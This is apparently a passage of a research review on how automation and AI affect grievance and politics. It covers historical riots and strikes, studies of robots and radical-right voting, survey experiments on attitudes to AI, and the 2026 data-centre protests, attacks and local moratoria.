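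In the parishes on the line, the chance of at least one strike in a four-year period rose by 8.3 percentage points. The number of strikes plus one, a common measure when some places had none, rose by about 11 per cent, so the proportional rise in strikes themselves was larger. There was no such rise in the years before the line came.

Strikes for higher wages rose by almost 10 per cent, while strikes against lay-offs and pay cuts rose by only about 3 per cent, so the strikers were probably not victims of electricity. Molinder and colleagues could identify only two strikes in the Swedish record for 1891 to 1920 that aimed to stop a new machine. Parishes on the line also had a labour force about 11 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and many of the new jobs needed medium skill. The rise in strikes was concentrated in parishes that were already industrial, where employers would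 have struggled to replace strikers. An employer who had just paid for electric machinery also lost more when it stood idle.

The strikers were probably workers with new bargaining power. But outside farming, where most of the extra strikes happened, the estimates for the two kinds of strike are too imprecise to tell apart.

On large farms, electric motors replaced hired labourers who had threshed and cleaned grain by hand, yet strikes by farm workers did not increase significantly. The labourers may still have been discontented. They had no lasting national union until 1918, and workers whose jobs are about to disappear have little to gain by striking. Strike statistics also don't count people who gave up and moved to town.

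Threshing jobs therefore disappeared in both countries, but England had riots while Sweden had hardly any recorded protest. The most likely reason is that Swedish electrification created other work nearby, as the manufacturing towns did for some English parishes. Swedish industrial workers fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory better than the English rioters do, because they got their leverage from being needed.

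### Robots and the radical right

By the time industrial robots spread through Western Europe in the 1990s, the workers they displaced could vote. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines elections in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Radical-right parties, such as the National Front in France and the League in Italy, combine nationalism with opposition to immigration.

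Anelli and colleagues measured people's exposure to robots by the work they would probably have done before the robots came. Current occupation can mislead, because a man who loses his job in a car factory and becomes a janitor in a restaurant would look safe from robots. The researchers used data from the early 1990s to estimate, from a person's age, sex, education and region, the probability of working in each occupation. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do that job, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the growth of robots in the country.

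In an invented example, a man would have had an even chance of being an assembler (score 0.9) or a driver (0.5), so his vulnerability is 0.7. If the country's stock of robots grew by 20 per cent, his exposure is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. A woman with a degree and a vulnerability of 0.2 has an exposure of 0.04 in the same election.

Companies buy more robots in good economic times, when voters may also be happier with mainstream parties, and this could hide some of the robots' effect on voting. The instrument is therefore the growth in robot use in other countries, which reflects advances in robotics but shouldn't depend on politics at home.

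According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone at the 25th, when average support was only about 5 per cent. In the north of France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. Support for the radical left rose too, but the effect was only a third as strong, according to Inkstick Media (2022).

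These numbers should probably be read with some caution, because the estimates in the study's working version vary with how exposure is measured. That version, *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), covers 14 countries. In it, a rise of one standard deviation in exposure adds 2.8 points to the radical-right vote when experts judge which jobs machines can do, but only 1.3 points when the scores come from what workers said about technology and jobs.

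A more serious problem is that the exposure measure is built from age, sex and education, and the main calculation does not control for these separately. If men with little schooling vote for the radical right because of immigration, some of that will look like an effect of robots. The instrument doesn't fix this, because it combines robot adoption in other countries with the same personal characteristics. When Anelli and colleagues add controls for social class and personal values, the estimated effect falls from 2.8 points to about 2.1. When they use only the region's exposure and control for age, sex and education, it is 1.4 points. Robots probably pushed some voters to the radical right, but an effect of one or two points is easier to defend than 2.8.

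In an interview with Dolan (2022), *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig himself warned against treating the study's findings as the only or main explanation of the radical right's success. Later elections support his warning, because factories do not adopt robots quickly enough to explain a party's vote share doubling in four years. *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* reports that Alternative for Germany rose from 10.4 per cent in 2021 to 20.8 per cent in 2025, and Austria's Freedom Party from 16.2 per cent in 2019 to 28.9 per cent in 2024.

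Another puzzle is that workers who lost out to robots did not turn mainly to parties that promise redistribution. Anelli and colleagues cite surveys in which workers in jobs at risk of automation want the government to do more about inequality. They suggest that promises of redistribution became harder to believe after the financial crisis, when governments had little money to spend. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's problem, except that here voters doubt that governments can pay. Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions also contributed. That would help explain why Swedish workers responded to a new technology with wage claims, while later Europeans responded with protest votes.

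Automation seems to affect voting partly through cultural attitudes. González-Rostani (2022) found in *Automation, Culture, and Vote Choice* that people more exposed to automation were more hostile to immigrants and more nostalgic, and that both attitudes were associated with support for the radical right. Some exposed workers withdrew from politics altogether. A study of 11 countries by Im, Mayer and colleagues, summarised by the British research institute IFOW, found that the radical right's gains came largely from mainstream right-wing parties.

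### Imports, computers and the voters who gained

Industrial robots may have affected the result of the 2016 US presidential election. *Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, found that support for Donald Trump was higher in areas where industry had adopted more robots, even after accounting for trade. The paper calculates that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election. However, Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences on voters could also have decided the result.

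Competition from Chinese imports is a useful comparison because it also destroyed factory jobs. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) found that American areas more exposed to these imports became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. An economic shock can thus make politics more extreme in either direction.

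Workers who benefit from new technology also affect politics. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 and measured how much their industries spent on computers and software. Workers with middle and high levels of education gained from this spending. They became more likely to vote, and more likely to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government. Gallego and colleagues call these workers "ordinary winners" and see them as a stabilising force. Studying only the losers would therefore overstate how much a technology unsettles politics as a whole.

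People may also react to inequality that has not harmed them personally. Dorn, Gstrein and Neumeier (2024) reviewed research on populism and concluded that the state of the whole economy seems to matter more to voters than their own finances. They list widening income gaps between people and between regions among the most important economic causes. This finding is close to relative deprivation, and it means a count of displaced workers could underestimate the number of angry voters.

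### Whether compensation helps

The evidence is mixed on whether compensating people for lost income makes them less likely to rebel. Jane Gingrich's *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019) compared workers exposed to automation in countries with more and less generous policies. It found little sign that social spending kept them from voting for right-wing populists.

Cutting welfare seems to affect how people vote. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Thiemo Fetzer studied the welfare cuts that the British government began in 2010, which hit some people and districts much harder than others. Support for the UK Independence Party rose more among those who lost more. Fetzer concludes that without the cuts, Britain might have voted to stay in the European Union. Leave won 51.9 per cent of the vote, so the cuts would have needed to shift only about two voters in a hundred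 to change the result. But districts with many welfare claimants had often been in decline for decades, so it is hard to be sure that the cuts alone changed how they voted.

Gingrich and Fetzer can both be right. People may come to see generous benefits as normal and give nobody credit for them, yet feel entitled to them when they are suddenly cut. Gurr's theory would predict this. New money can also reduce support for populists, at least in one Italian case. In *Populist Voting and Losers' Discontent* (2022), Giuseppe Albanese, Guglielmo Barone and Guido de Blasio compared towns on either side of a regional border and found less populist support on the side that received more European Union development funds.

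Colantone is fairly optimistic about paying for compensation. He told Bocconi University that imports from China ruined whole industrial districts, whereas companies that buy robots are usually successful and their profits could finance redistribution. With AI, this depends on where the profits go, because a government can tax a local car factory that has installed robots but may be unable to tax a foreign AI developer's profits. The countries with the least income from AI could therefore find it hardest to compensate their workers.

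### What carries over to AI

Threshing machines and robots replaced manual workers, but many of the jobs most exposed to generative AI are office jobs that attract graduates. Gallego and colleagues found that these workers rewarded governments for the gains that computers brought them. If AI reverses those gains, mainstream parties could lose some of their most reliable voters. Graduates also expect more from their careers than a farm labourer did in 1830, so the same loss of income could leave them further below their expectations.

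There is a little direct evidence about AI. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?*, a working paper that covers 26 European countries, measures how far the abilities described in AI patents overlap with the tasks in each occupation. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. But the survey interviews took place between 2016 and May 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so respondents cannot have been reacting to chatbots like it. The result may also reflect the kind of people who hold these jobs more than any effect of AI.

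AI could be more disruptive than robots were if it changes work faster. Caprettini and Voth write that more recent technologies mostly displaced small groups of workers gradually and created skilled jobs at the same time, whereas threshing machines quickly removed the main winter income of a large part of the workforce and offered little in return. They warn that although unrest over lost jobs has been rare since then, it may not remain so. So far AI looks more like the gradual cases, with fewer first jobs for young people in some countries and little change in total employment. That could change if AI improves at many kinds of work at once, because a displaced clerk would then have fewer other jobs to move into. In England and Sweden, whether other work was available nearby seems to have determined whether there were riots or relative calm.

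AI could also weaken the threat that Acemoglu and Robinson's theory depends on. Swedish workers won concessions because employers needed them. If AI can do a job, the person who used to do it can't stop production by going on strike. The engineers and electricians who keep data centres running may gain bargaining power, but there are far fewer of them. People who lose bargaining power at work can still vote and riot, so AI might shift conflict from wages to politics.

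None of these studies shows people rebelling because they lacked access to a technology. English labourers did not want threshing machines of their own. In Sweden, strikes increased in parishes with electricity relative to parishes without it. If people without it resented that, they did not express it by striking more than people who had it. The grievance in each case was about income or bargaining power, so cheap access to frontier models would not remove it. How countries react when another state denies them a technology is a separate question that these studies do not address.

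The historical record is also discouraging for anyone who hopes that public anger will produce safety rules. Unrest in 1830 preceded a reform of Parliament, and robots increased support for parties that campaign mainly about immigration and national identity. (Some of these parties do propose taxes on companies that use robots, according to Anelli and colleagues.)

Votes for such parties could still affect AI safety indirectly. In the study of robots, protectionist right-wing parties, which tend to distrust international institutions, gained support, and pro-trade parties on the left and right lost it. Governments led by protectionist parties might be less willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres or to accept a shared limit on AI development. If so, domestic anger about jobs would make rivalry between states harder to manage, even if voters weren't thinking about the AI race.

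## Surveys and experiments on how people react to AI

People usually have to be unhappy about AI before they protest or change their vote because of it, and pollsters can ask whether they are. But someone who worries about AI may not want higher welfare benefits, someone who wants higher benefits may not want AI slowed down, and someone who wants AI slowed down may still vote for their usual party.

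### What people tell pollsters

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans), and 8 per cent said too slowly.

The poll also asked how important various goals should be to the government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These answers suggest that the public prefers safety rules to a race to develop AI. However, respondents could call every goal important, so the poll doesn't show which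 ones they would give up. Also, 39 per cent trusted neither main party to handle AI well, so many voters have no main party to support on this issue.

Recent American polls about the gains from AI mostly ask who should get them. In June 2026 the research firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether AI companies should have to hand half of their stock to a public fund. Sixty-nine per cent were in favour, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) reports 64 per cent support when the question mentioned that Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, backed the idea. In a JUST Capital survey, 65 per cent said that everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

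Wording can strongly affect the results of such polls. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* describes one that made people choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving technology companies incentives to keep America ahead. Nearly 60 per cent chose the workers, including half of Trump voters. But the second option also included the possibility that companies would profit while eliminating American jobs, and more people would probably have chosen it without those words.

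People are much more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in their country than about its effect on their own. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among respondents who had read no political message, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24 per cent expected it to increase them. In Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, an American survey, only 24 per cent saw AI as a threat to their own career, while 31 per cent saw an opportunity and 38 per cent expected little effect. In research by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) in the United States and Germany, most respondents thought that digital technology and automation threatened overall employment and increased inequality, but only a quarter were concerned about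 their own prospects.

The research on populism suggests that fear for other people's jobs can still affect elections. But it is less likely to make people protest than a personal loss like that of the English labourers in 1830.

American pessimism about technology's effect on jobs is also fairly new. Pulsenomics' *Is AI Weakening America’s Animal Spirits?* compares answers to a question asked each November. From 2019 to 2023, Americans on balance thought that new technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. This optimism weakened sharply in 2024 and turned into pessimism in 2025.

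People in poorer countries may be more hopeful. In a 21-country survey in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, half of respondents thought their job could be automated, but six in ten expected AI to affect their employment positively. In countries with low or medium levels of development, 70 per cent expected AI to make them more productive. So far, they don't seem to resent AI. But Gurr's theory of revolt suggests that high hopes can be dangerous, because people who feel entitled to AI's benefits will be angrier if the benefits never arrive.

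### Whether warnings make people worry

Polls can't show how fear of automation affects people's politics, because people who fear it also differ from others in age, schooling and many other ways. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to read a warning about automation.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three early experiments on how people respond to information about workplace automation. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that raising awareness of automation did not reduce opposition to globalisation or increase support for policies to prepare workers. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia note in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024) that the information changed respondents' beliefs about the risk of automation, whether to jobs in general or to their own, but not the policies they wanted.

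*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Zhang and Anil Menon told 2,440 American adults that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found this forecast more credible than the nearer ones. If they are right, warnings about the next few years could cause more worry once people see layoffs around them.

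Using AI doesn't necessarily make people worry either. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age people in Britain three tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work, and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. The encouraged group was no more afraid of losing their jobs than the control group and had a better opinion of AI. This is weak evidence about AI today. ChatGPT could do much less in 2023, and everyone in the sample already had an account, so they were probably keener on AI than most people.

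People may be easier to reassure about automation than to alarm. Participants became less concerned when Arntz and colleagues gave them scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labour market.

### Compensation or a slower pace

People who worry about technology might want the government to compensate those who lose out or to slow the technology down. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, compared these preferences in a survey of 3,100 people in the Spanish workforce in late 2018. Before asking about policy, they asked a random third of respondents how technological change would affect their job prospects. The others first answered questions about trade or the environment, or went straight to the policy questions.

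Thinking about technology made people somewhat more supportive of slowing its adoption at work. The effect came from people who were likely to be pessimistic about technology. Only the technology group reported how worried they were, so the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict everyone's pessimism from characteristics such as age, income and ideology. Support for unemployment benefits and social services hardly changed. With about 1,000 people in the technology group and about 500 in the control group, the experiment would very probably have detected a half-point shift on the ten-point scales for these policies, if the answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5.

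Among Spaniards in the control group, 66 per cent wanted the government to speed up the adoption of technology and less than 5 per cent wanted to slow it down. These results contrast sharply with the American poll of 2026, but the two questions differ too much to measure a trend.

Other studies suggest that people worried about AI would rather slow it down than be compensated. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax or AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez found that people who see AI as a threat tend to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt.

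Haslberger and colleagues found almost the opposite among people who had just used ChatGPT, who were less likely to support government limits on AI but more supportive of progressive social policy. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to benefit from AI and wanted the government to look after those who would not. People who feel threatened may therefore want AI slowed down, while satisfied users may want compensation for people who lose out. However, Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* found that telling American workers how likely their occupation was to lose jobs changed how much tax and government support they wanted, which conflicts with Zhang's results.

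These experiments are about jobs, but people might also object to unequal gains. In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, Vesely and Amaris (2025) asked 750 people to choose how income should be distributed in various scenarios. People chose modestly more equal distributions in scenarios where the initial inequality could be due to AI than in those where it could not.

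Telling people about inequality often has little effect. *How do people of different political leanings respond to information* describes an experiment in which some respondents learned how much more chief executives earn than average workers, or how much more the top tenth earn than the bottom tenth. On average this barely increased support for redistribution, but people on the far right became much more supportive. This is a little surprising because displaced workers in Europe have often turned to radical right parties instead of ones that promise redistribution. The result suggests that some of those voters might welcome a plan to share the income from AI if their own party proposed it.

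A more direct test is under way in the United States. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to tell half of 1,500 respondents that AI may raise the returns to owning assets such as software and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of these. This information comes after the survey's questions about regulating AI, so the results will show whether it affects people's views on wealth and taxes on capital, but not whether it makes them want AI slowed down.

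Vesely and Amaris varied the source of an income gap, and Haslberger and colleagues varied whether people used a tool they all already had. Neither experiment shows how people would react to learning that others can use a much better model than they can.

Like support for a tax on automation, even strong support for slowing AI down might not improve safety, because a government could limit the use of AI in offices without restricting the training of frontier models.

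### Whom people blame

How grievance over lost jobs affects AI policy depends partly on whom people blame. Those who blame AI companies may demand rules for those companies, while those who blame foreigners may demand tariffs and border controls.

Earlier automation often led people to blame foreigners. Wu's *Misattributed blame* (2022) argues that people who lose out economically often misidentify the cause. Workers in occupations at high risk of automation were more likely to oppose trade and immigration, even though restricting either would not stop automation. Buzzelli's *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (2023), based on a survey of six advanced economies, reached a similar conclusion about migrants and suggests that a loss of social status helps explain the pattern.

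Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people in Zhang's experiments kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs. Those views may have had little to do with jobs.

People can also blame governments for what companies do. Guisinger and Brutger showed almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada different accounts of factory closures by General Motors. Respondents readily shifted blame from the company to the government. If AI layoffs have the same effect, a government might respond by regulating AI companies, or it might try to distract voters by blaming a foreign culprit.

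AI, like globalisation, can lower prices and destroy jobs. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues compared the two in a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Participants in such experiments judge invented scenarios whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters to them. Magistro and colleagues conclude that attitudes to AI and to globalisation have common foundations.

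Politicians may not be able to exploit AI as easily, though. Battiston and colleagues cite another experiment, in which job losses from automation and AI won less support than offshoring did for candidates who promised to protect workers. A foreign factory is easier to blame than software that voters may also use at home. But AI has visible owners, and most Americans in the Verasight poll were willing to take half of AI companies' stock. People may therefore blame AI companies more readily than they blamed the makers of industrial robots.

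Opinions about AI could also divide along party lines. Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI already matched people's political preferences and could easily be politicised. Battiston and colleagues are more sceptical, because political messages about AI made people in their experiment more moderate. Pessimists became less worried after an optimistic message, and optimists became more worried after a pessimistic one. Both findings may be right, because Battiston and colleagues attributed their messages to a fictitious politician, and voters might react differently to the same message from the leader of a party they hate.

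### From an opinion to an act

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people did what they said they would, by offering respondents a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. One supported AI and automation, one called for protecting workers from them, and one combined both aims. Almost 43 per cent said that they would sign one, but only about 3 per cent of the sample did. That is about one in fourteen of those who said they would, even though signing takes a minute and carries no risk. Actual willingness may be somewhat higher, because the link appeared only at the end of the survey, when some people had probably lost interest.

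The people who did sign weren't especially angry. Fifty-two per cent chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. The pessimistic message raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of the petitions. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the effect on policy views had disappeared.

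However, reading a message once is a poor substitute for losing a job. Haslberger and colleagues point out that information given in experiments often fails to change behaviour even where real exposure to technology does. The experiments are therefore some evidence that speeches and headlines have little lasting effect, but weaker evidence that layoffs would have little lasting effect.

Fear of AI might make people less politically active. *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, from the University of Vienna, describes experiments in Britain and the United States by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs. People who read that AI would replace human labour trusted democratic institutions less, and were less willing to engage politically with AI, than people who read that it would create jobs. If this happens outside experiments, job losses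 could lead people to give up on politics instead of rioting. That would weaken the argument that inequality leads to unrest, but it would also make an unhappy public less likely to press politicians for safety rules.

Low trust could also help populist parties, but the survey evidence conflicts. Golin and Rauh found that American workers who feared automation more also had more populist attitudes, although this is only a correlation. In Europe, the patent-based study of 26 countries linked exposure to AI with support for the radical right. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found instead that Western European workers in exposed occupations were less likely to support the populist right, the left or redistribution, and more likely to support the mainstream right. It argues that these workers tend to expect AI to raise their pay. Workers exposed to AI therefore do not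 necessarily fear it, and these voters could change their minds if their pay does not rise.

Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, doubt that experiments in which people imagine losing their job to AI can predict real behaviour. They point to Andrew Yang, whose 2020 US presidential campaign centred on technological unemployment and failed to attract broad support. But his campaign took place before ChatGPT was released and before Americans became pessimistic about technology and jobs.

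Stated attitudes are probably most useful for predicting easy things that many people already do, such as voting. They can also show politicians which policies would be popular. They are much less useful for predicting strikes and demonstrations, which depend on organisation and on whether people expect others to join in. But even a small share of a large population can be a lot of people. Battiston and colleagues calculate that their 3 per cent would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States.

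Polls are least useful for predicting violence, because a few people are enough to carry it out. If, hypothetically, one in every 10,000 Americans who think AI is developing too fast were prepared to attack a data centre, that would be about 17,000 people. The AP-NORC poll included roughly 1,370 people who thought AI was developing too fast, so it would most likely have included nobody prepared to attack, and anyone who was would have had good reason not to tell a pollster.

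## Protest, violence and new laws against AI since 2025

Since 2025, people who object to AI have mostly protested against data centres. A data centre is an easier target than a model because it has a known location and residents can ask the local council to refuse it a permit. Many of the complaints are about the building itself, so the size of the protests does not directly measure how people feel about AI.

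### Protests in the United States and Europe

On 18 July 2026, Americans held a National Day of Action aimed at 120 construction projects in 37 states. Humans First, a right-wing non-profit, announced it, according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, dozens of people stood in heavy rain outside the borough hall and shouted, "We want water, not AI!" The protests reminded the magazine's reporter of both the Tea Party, a right-wing movement of the 2010s, and the left-wing Occupy Wall Street.

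Activists held more than 40 further actions in August, often aimed at politicians who take money from technology companies. In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI* describes several of them:

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August | Ypsilanti, Michigan | More than 100 | Pollution and security risks from a planned data centre for nuclear weapons research |
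| 10 August | OpenAI's lobbying office, Washington | Not given (police made arrests) | AI's effects in general |
| 12 August | Palantir's office, New York | More than 300 | The software company's part in deportations |
| 12 August | Hazleton, Pennsylvania | Dozens | Energy use, and political donations from technology billionaires |
| 13 August | Union County, New Jersey | Scores | Chatbots' effects on young people, surveillance, and political donations from AI companies |

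More than a thousand people took part, or only about 25 per action. Two activists wrote the article, so the figures are unlikely to be too low.

The European protests, called Stop Dirty Data Centres, took place on 6 and 7 November. On the Friday, protesters in Amsterdam entered a site where Microsoft is building a data centre, and riot police cleared it and arrested more than 200 people. All were free by Saturday afternoon, according to Xinhua's *Europe faces growing backlash against data centers amid resource concerns* (2026), which cites the Dutch broadcaster NOS. In Warsaw, demonstrators outside parliament chanted "People First, Data Second", and residents of nearby Piaseczno collected signatures for a pause in permits.

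Ireland's first national protest against data centres took place in Dublin on the Saturday. The Irish Times put the crowd in the hundreds, while the broadcaster RTE put it at about 2,000. Another 1,300 people gathered in Helsinki, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026), and smaller demonstrations took place elsewhere in Finland.

The European campaigners wanted a temporary halt to large new data centres, disclosure of the centres' electricity and water needs, environmental assessments and proper consultation. Electricity demand matters particularly in Ireland, where data centres used 23 per cent of metered supply in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2015.

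These crowds are small, even though Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their own community. Battiston and colleagues found a similar gap with petitions, where few of the people who said they would sign one did so.

### Attacks on people and buildings

The most serious attack took place in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas of travelling there to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, states in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that police found him with kerosene and a document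 that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

His writings warned of "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). If the charges are true, his motive was the danger of AI itself and had little to do with who profits from it. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the man's mental health also emerged in court, so his stated beliefs may only partly explain the attack.

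In mid-September, vandals in Montreal smashed the windows of a building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute, and sprayed slogans on the walls, including "burn the data centers". They also damaged an AI company's building nearby. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police believe about ten people were involved. The slogan does not explain why the vandals wanted to destroy data centers.

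Neither attack resembles the Captain Swing riots, in which people destroyed machines that deprived them of winter wages. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are some evidence that violence over AI may not come mainly from workers who have lost their jobs.

### New limits on data centres

In June 2026 the New York legislature passed a bill that would have created the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres in the United States. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work, and on 14 July she instead imposed a pause of up to a year by executive order. *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (ABC11, 2026) quotes her as saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill". Legislators were still pressing for a law on 27 July, according to *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data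 center rules* (French, 2026).

The order stops state environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. That is less than a third of the power of Huawei's site at Horinger, so the order covers any site large enough to matter for training frontier models. But according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, it doesn't apply to local permits, to projects whose state applications were already complete, or to sites used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research.

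It is hard to tell how much construction the order prevents. New York had not been a destination for the largest data centres, but Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state* reports that companies had asked to connect data centres needing nearly 12 gigawatts to the state's grid, most of it in 2025. Some of these data centres would probably never have been built anyway, since a developer can apply in several places and build in one.

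Other states have done less. Maine's legislature also approved a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed moratoriums, but these have made little progress. Cities and townships have acted faster. Seattle became the largest American city with a moratorium after four companies sought permits for at least five large data centres there, according to *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026).

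On 3 November, voters in 41 local contests voted on data centres, and in 40 of them they favoured limits. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 approved measures that limit data centres or express opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13, voters presumably rejected proposals that would have helped data centres. The exception among the 41 was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

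Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, calculate that 77 per cent of 265,967 votes went to restrictions on data centres. But the contests averaged only about 6,000 votes each, and opponents of data centres had often put the question on the ballot themselves. Towns without such opposition don't hold these votes, so the results can't be used to predict what an average town would do.

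### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their critics also fought over who would sit in Congress. Data centres had already helped Democrats win in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in November 2025, according to *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025). By the summer of 2026, candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their campaign websites, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Data centres were by far the most common AI topic.

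At first the issue did not divide the parties neatly. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor called his opponent "data center David Crowley". Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that a Republican in Wyoming won a primary for the House of Representatives after promising to "stop data centers", and that the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan called for state and federal moratoriums. Some candidates seem to have followed their voters. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) says that voters kept raising the subject with William Lawrence, a Democrat in Michigan. He told reporters that he had not expected data centres to be part of his campaign, but that developers had proposed four in the district since he entered the race.

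Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) links their gains to AI. The magazine had scored every member of Congress from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the winners were boosters too. If 80 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters, about 12 of the 15 losers would be boosters by chance alone. Voters were also unhappy about prices and corruption, and a swing against the president's party would have removed Republicans in marginal seats whatever they thought of AI.

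Ohio and South Carolina are better cases, because data centres were central to both campaigns. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham after running advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline". But nobody can say how either race would have gone without the advertisements.

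The belief that data centres lost Husted the seat may matter more than whether they did. *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a memo, leaked in August, in which the Republican Party's Senate campaign organisation warned AI companies that politicians would "not go near the next one" if Husted lost and data centres got the blame.

### What people were angry about

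Very little of this is a reaction to unequal access in the sense of being unable to use or build AI. Protesters in Kenilworth and Warsaw wanted less AI construction nearby and did not ask for better models or their own chips.

Most stated complaints are about the local effects of data centres. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the grid. In a Gallup poll cited by Slade and colleagues, 72 per cent mentioned the environment or quality of life. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, considers some local concerns real and others overstated, but even an overstated fear about water can decide a vote.

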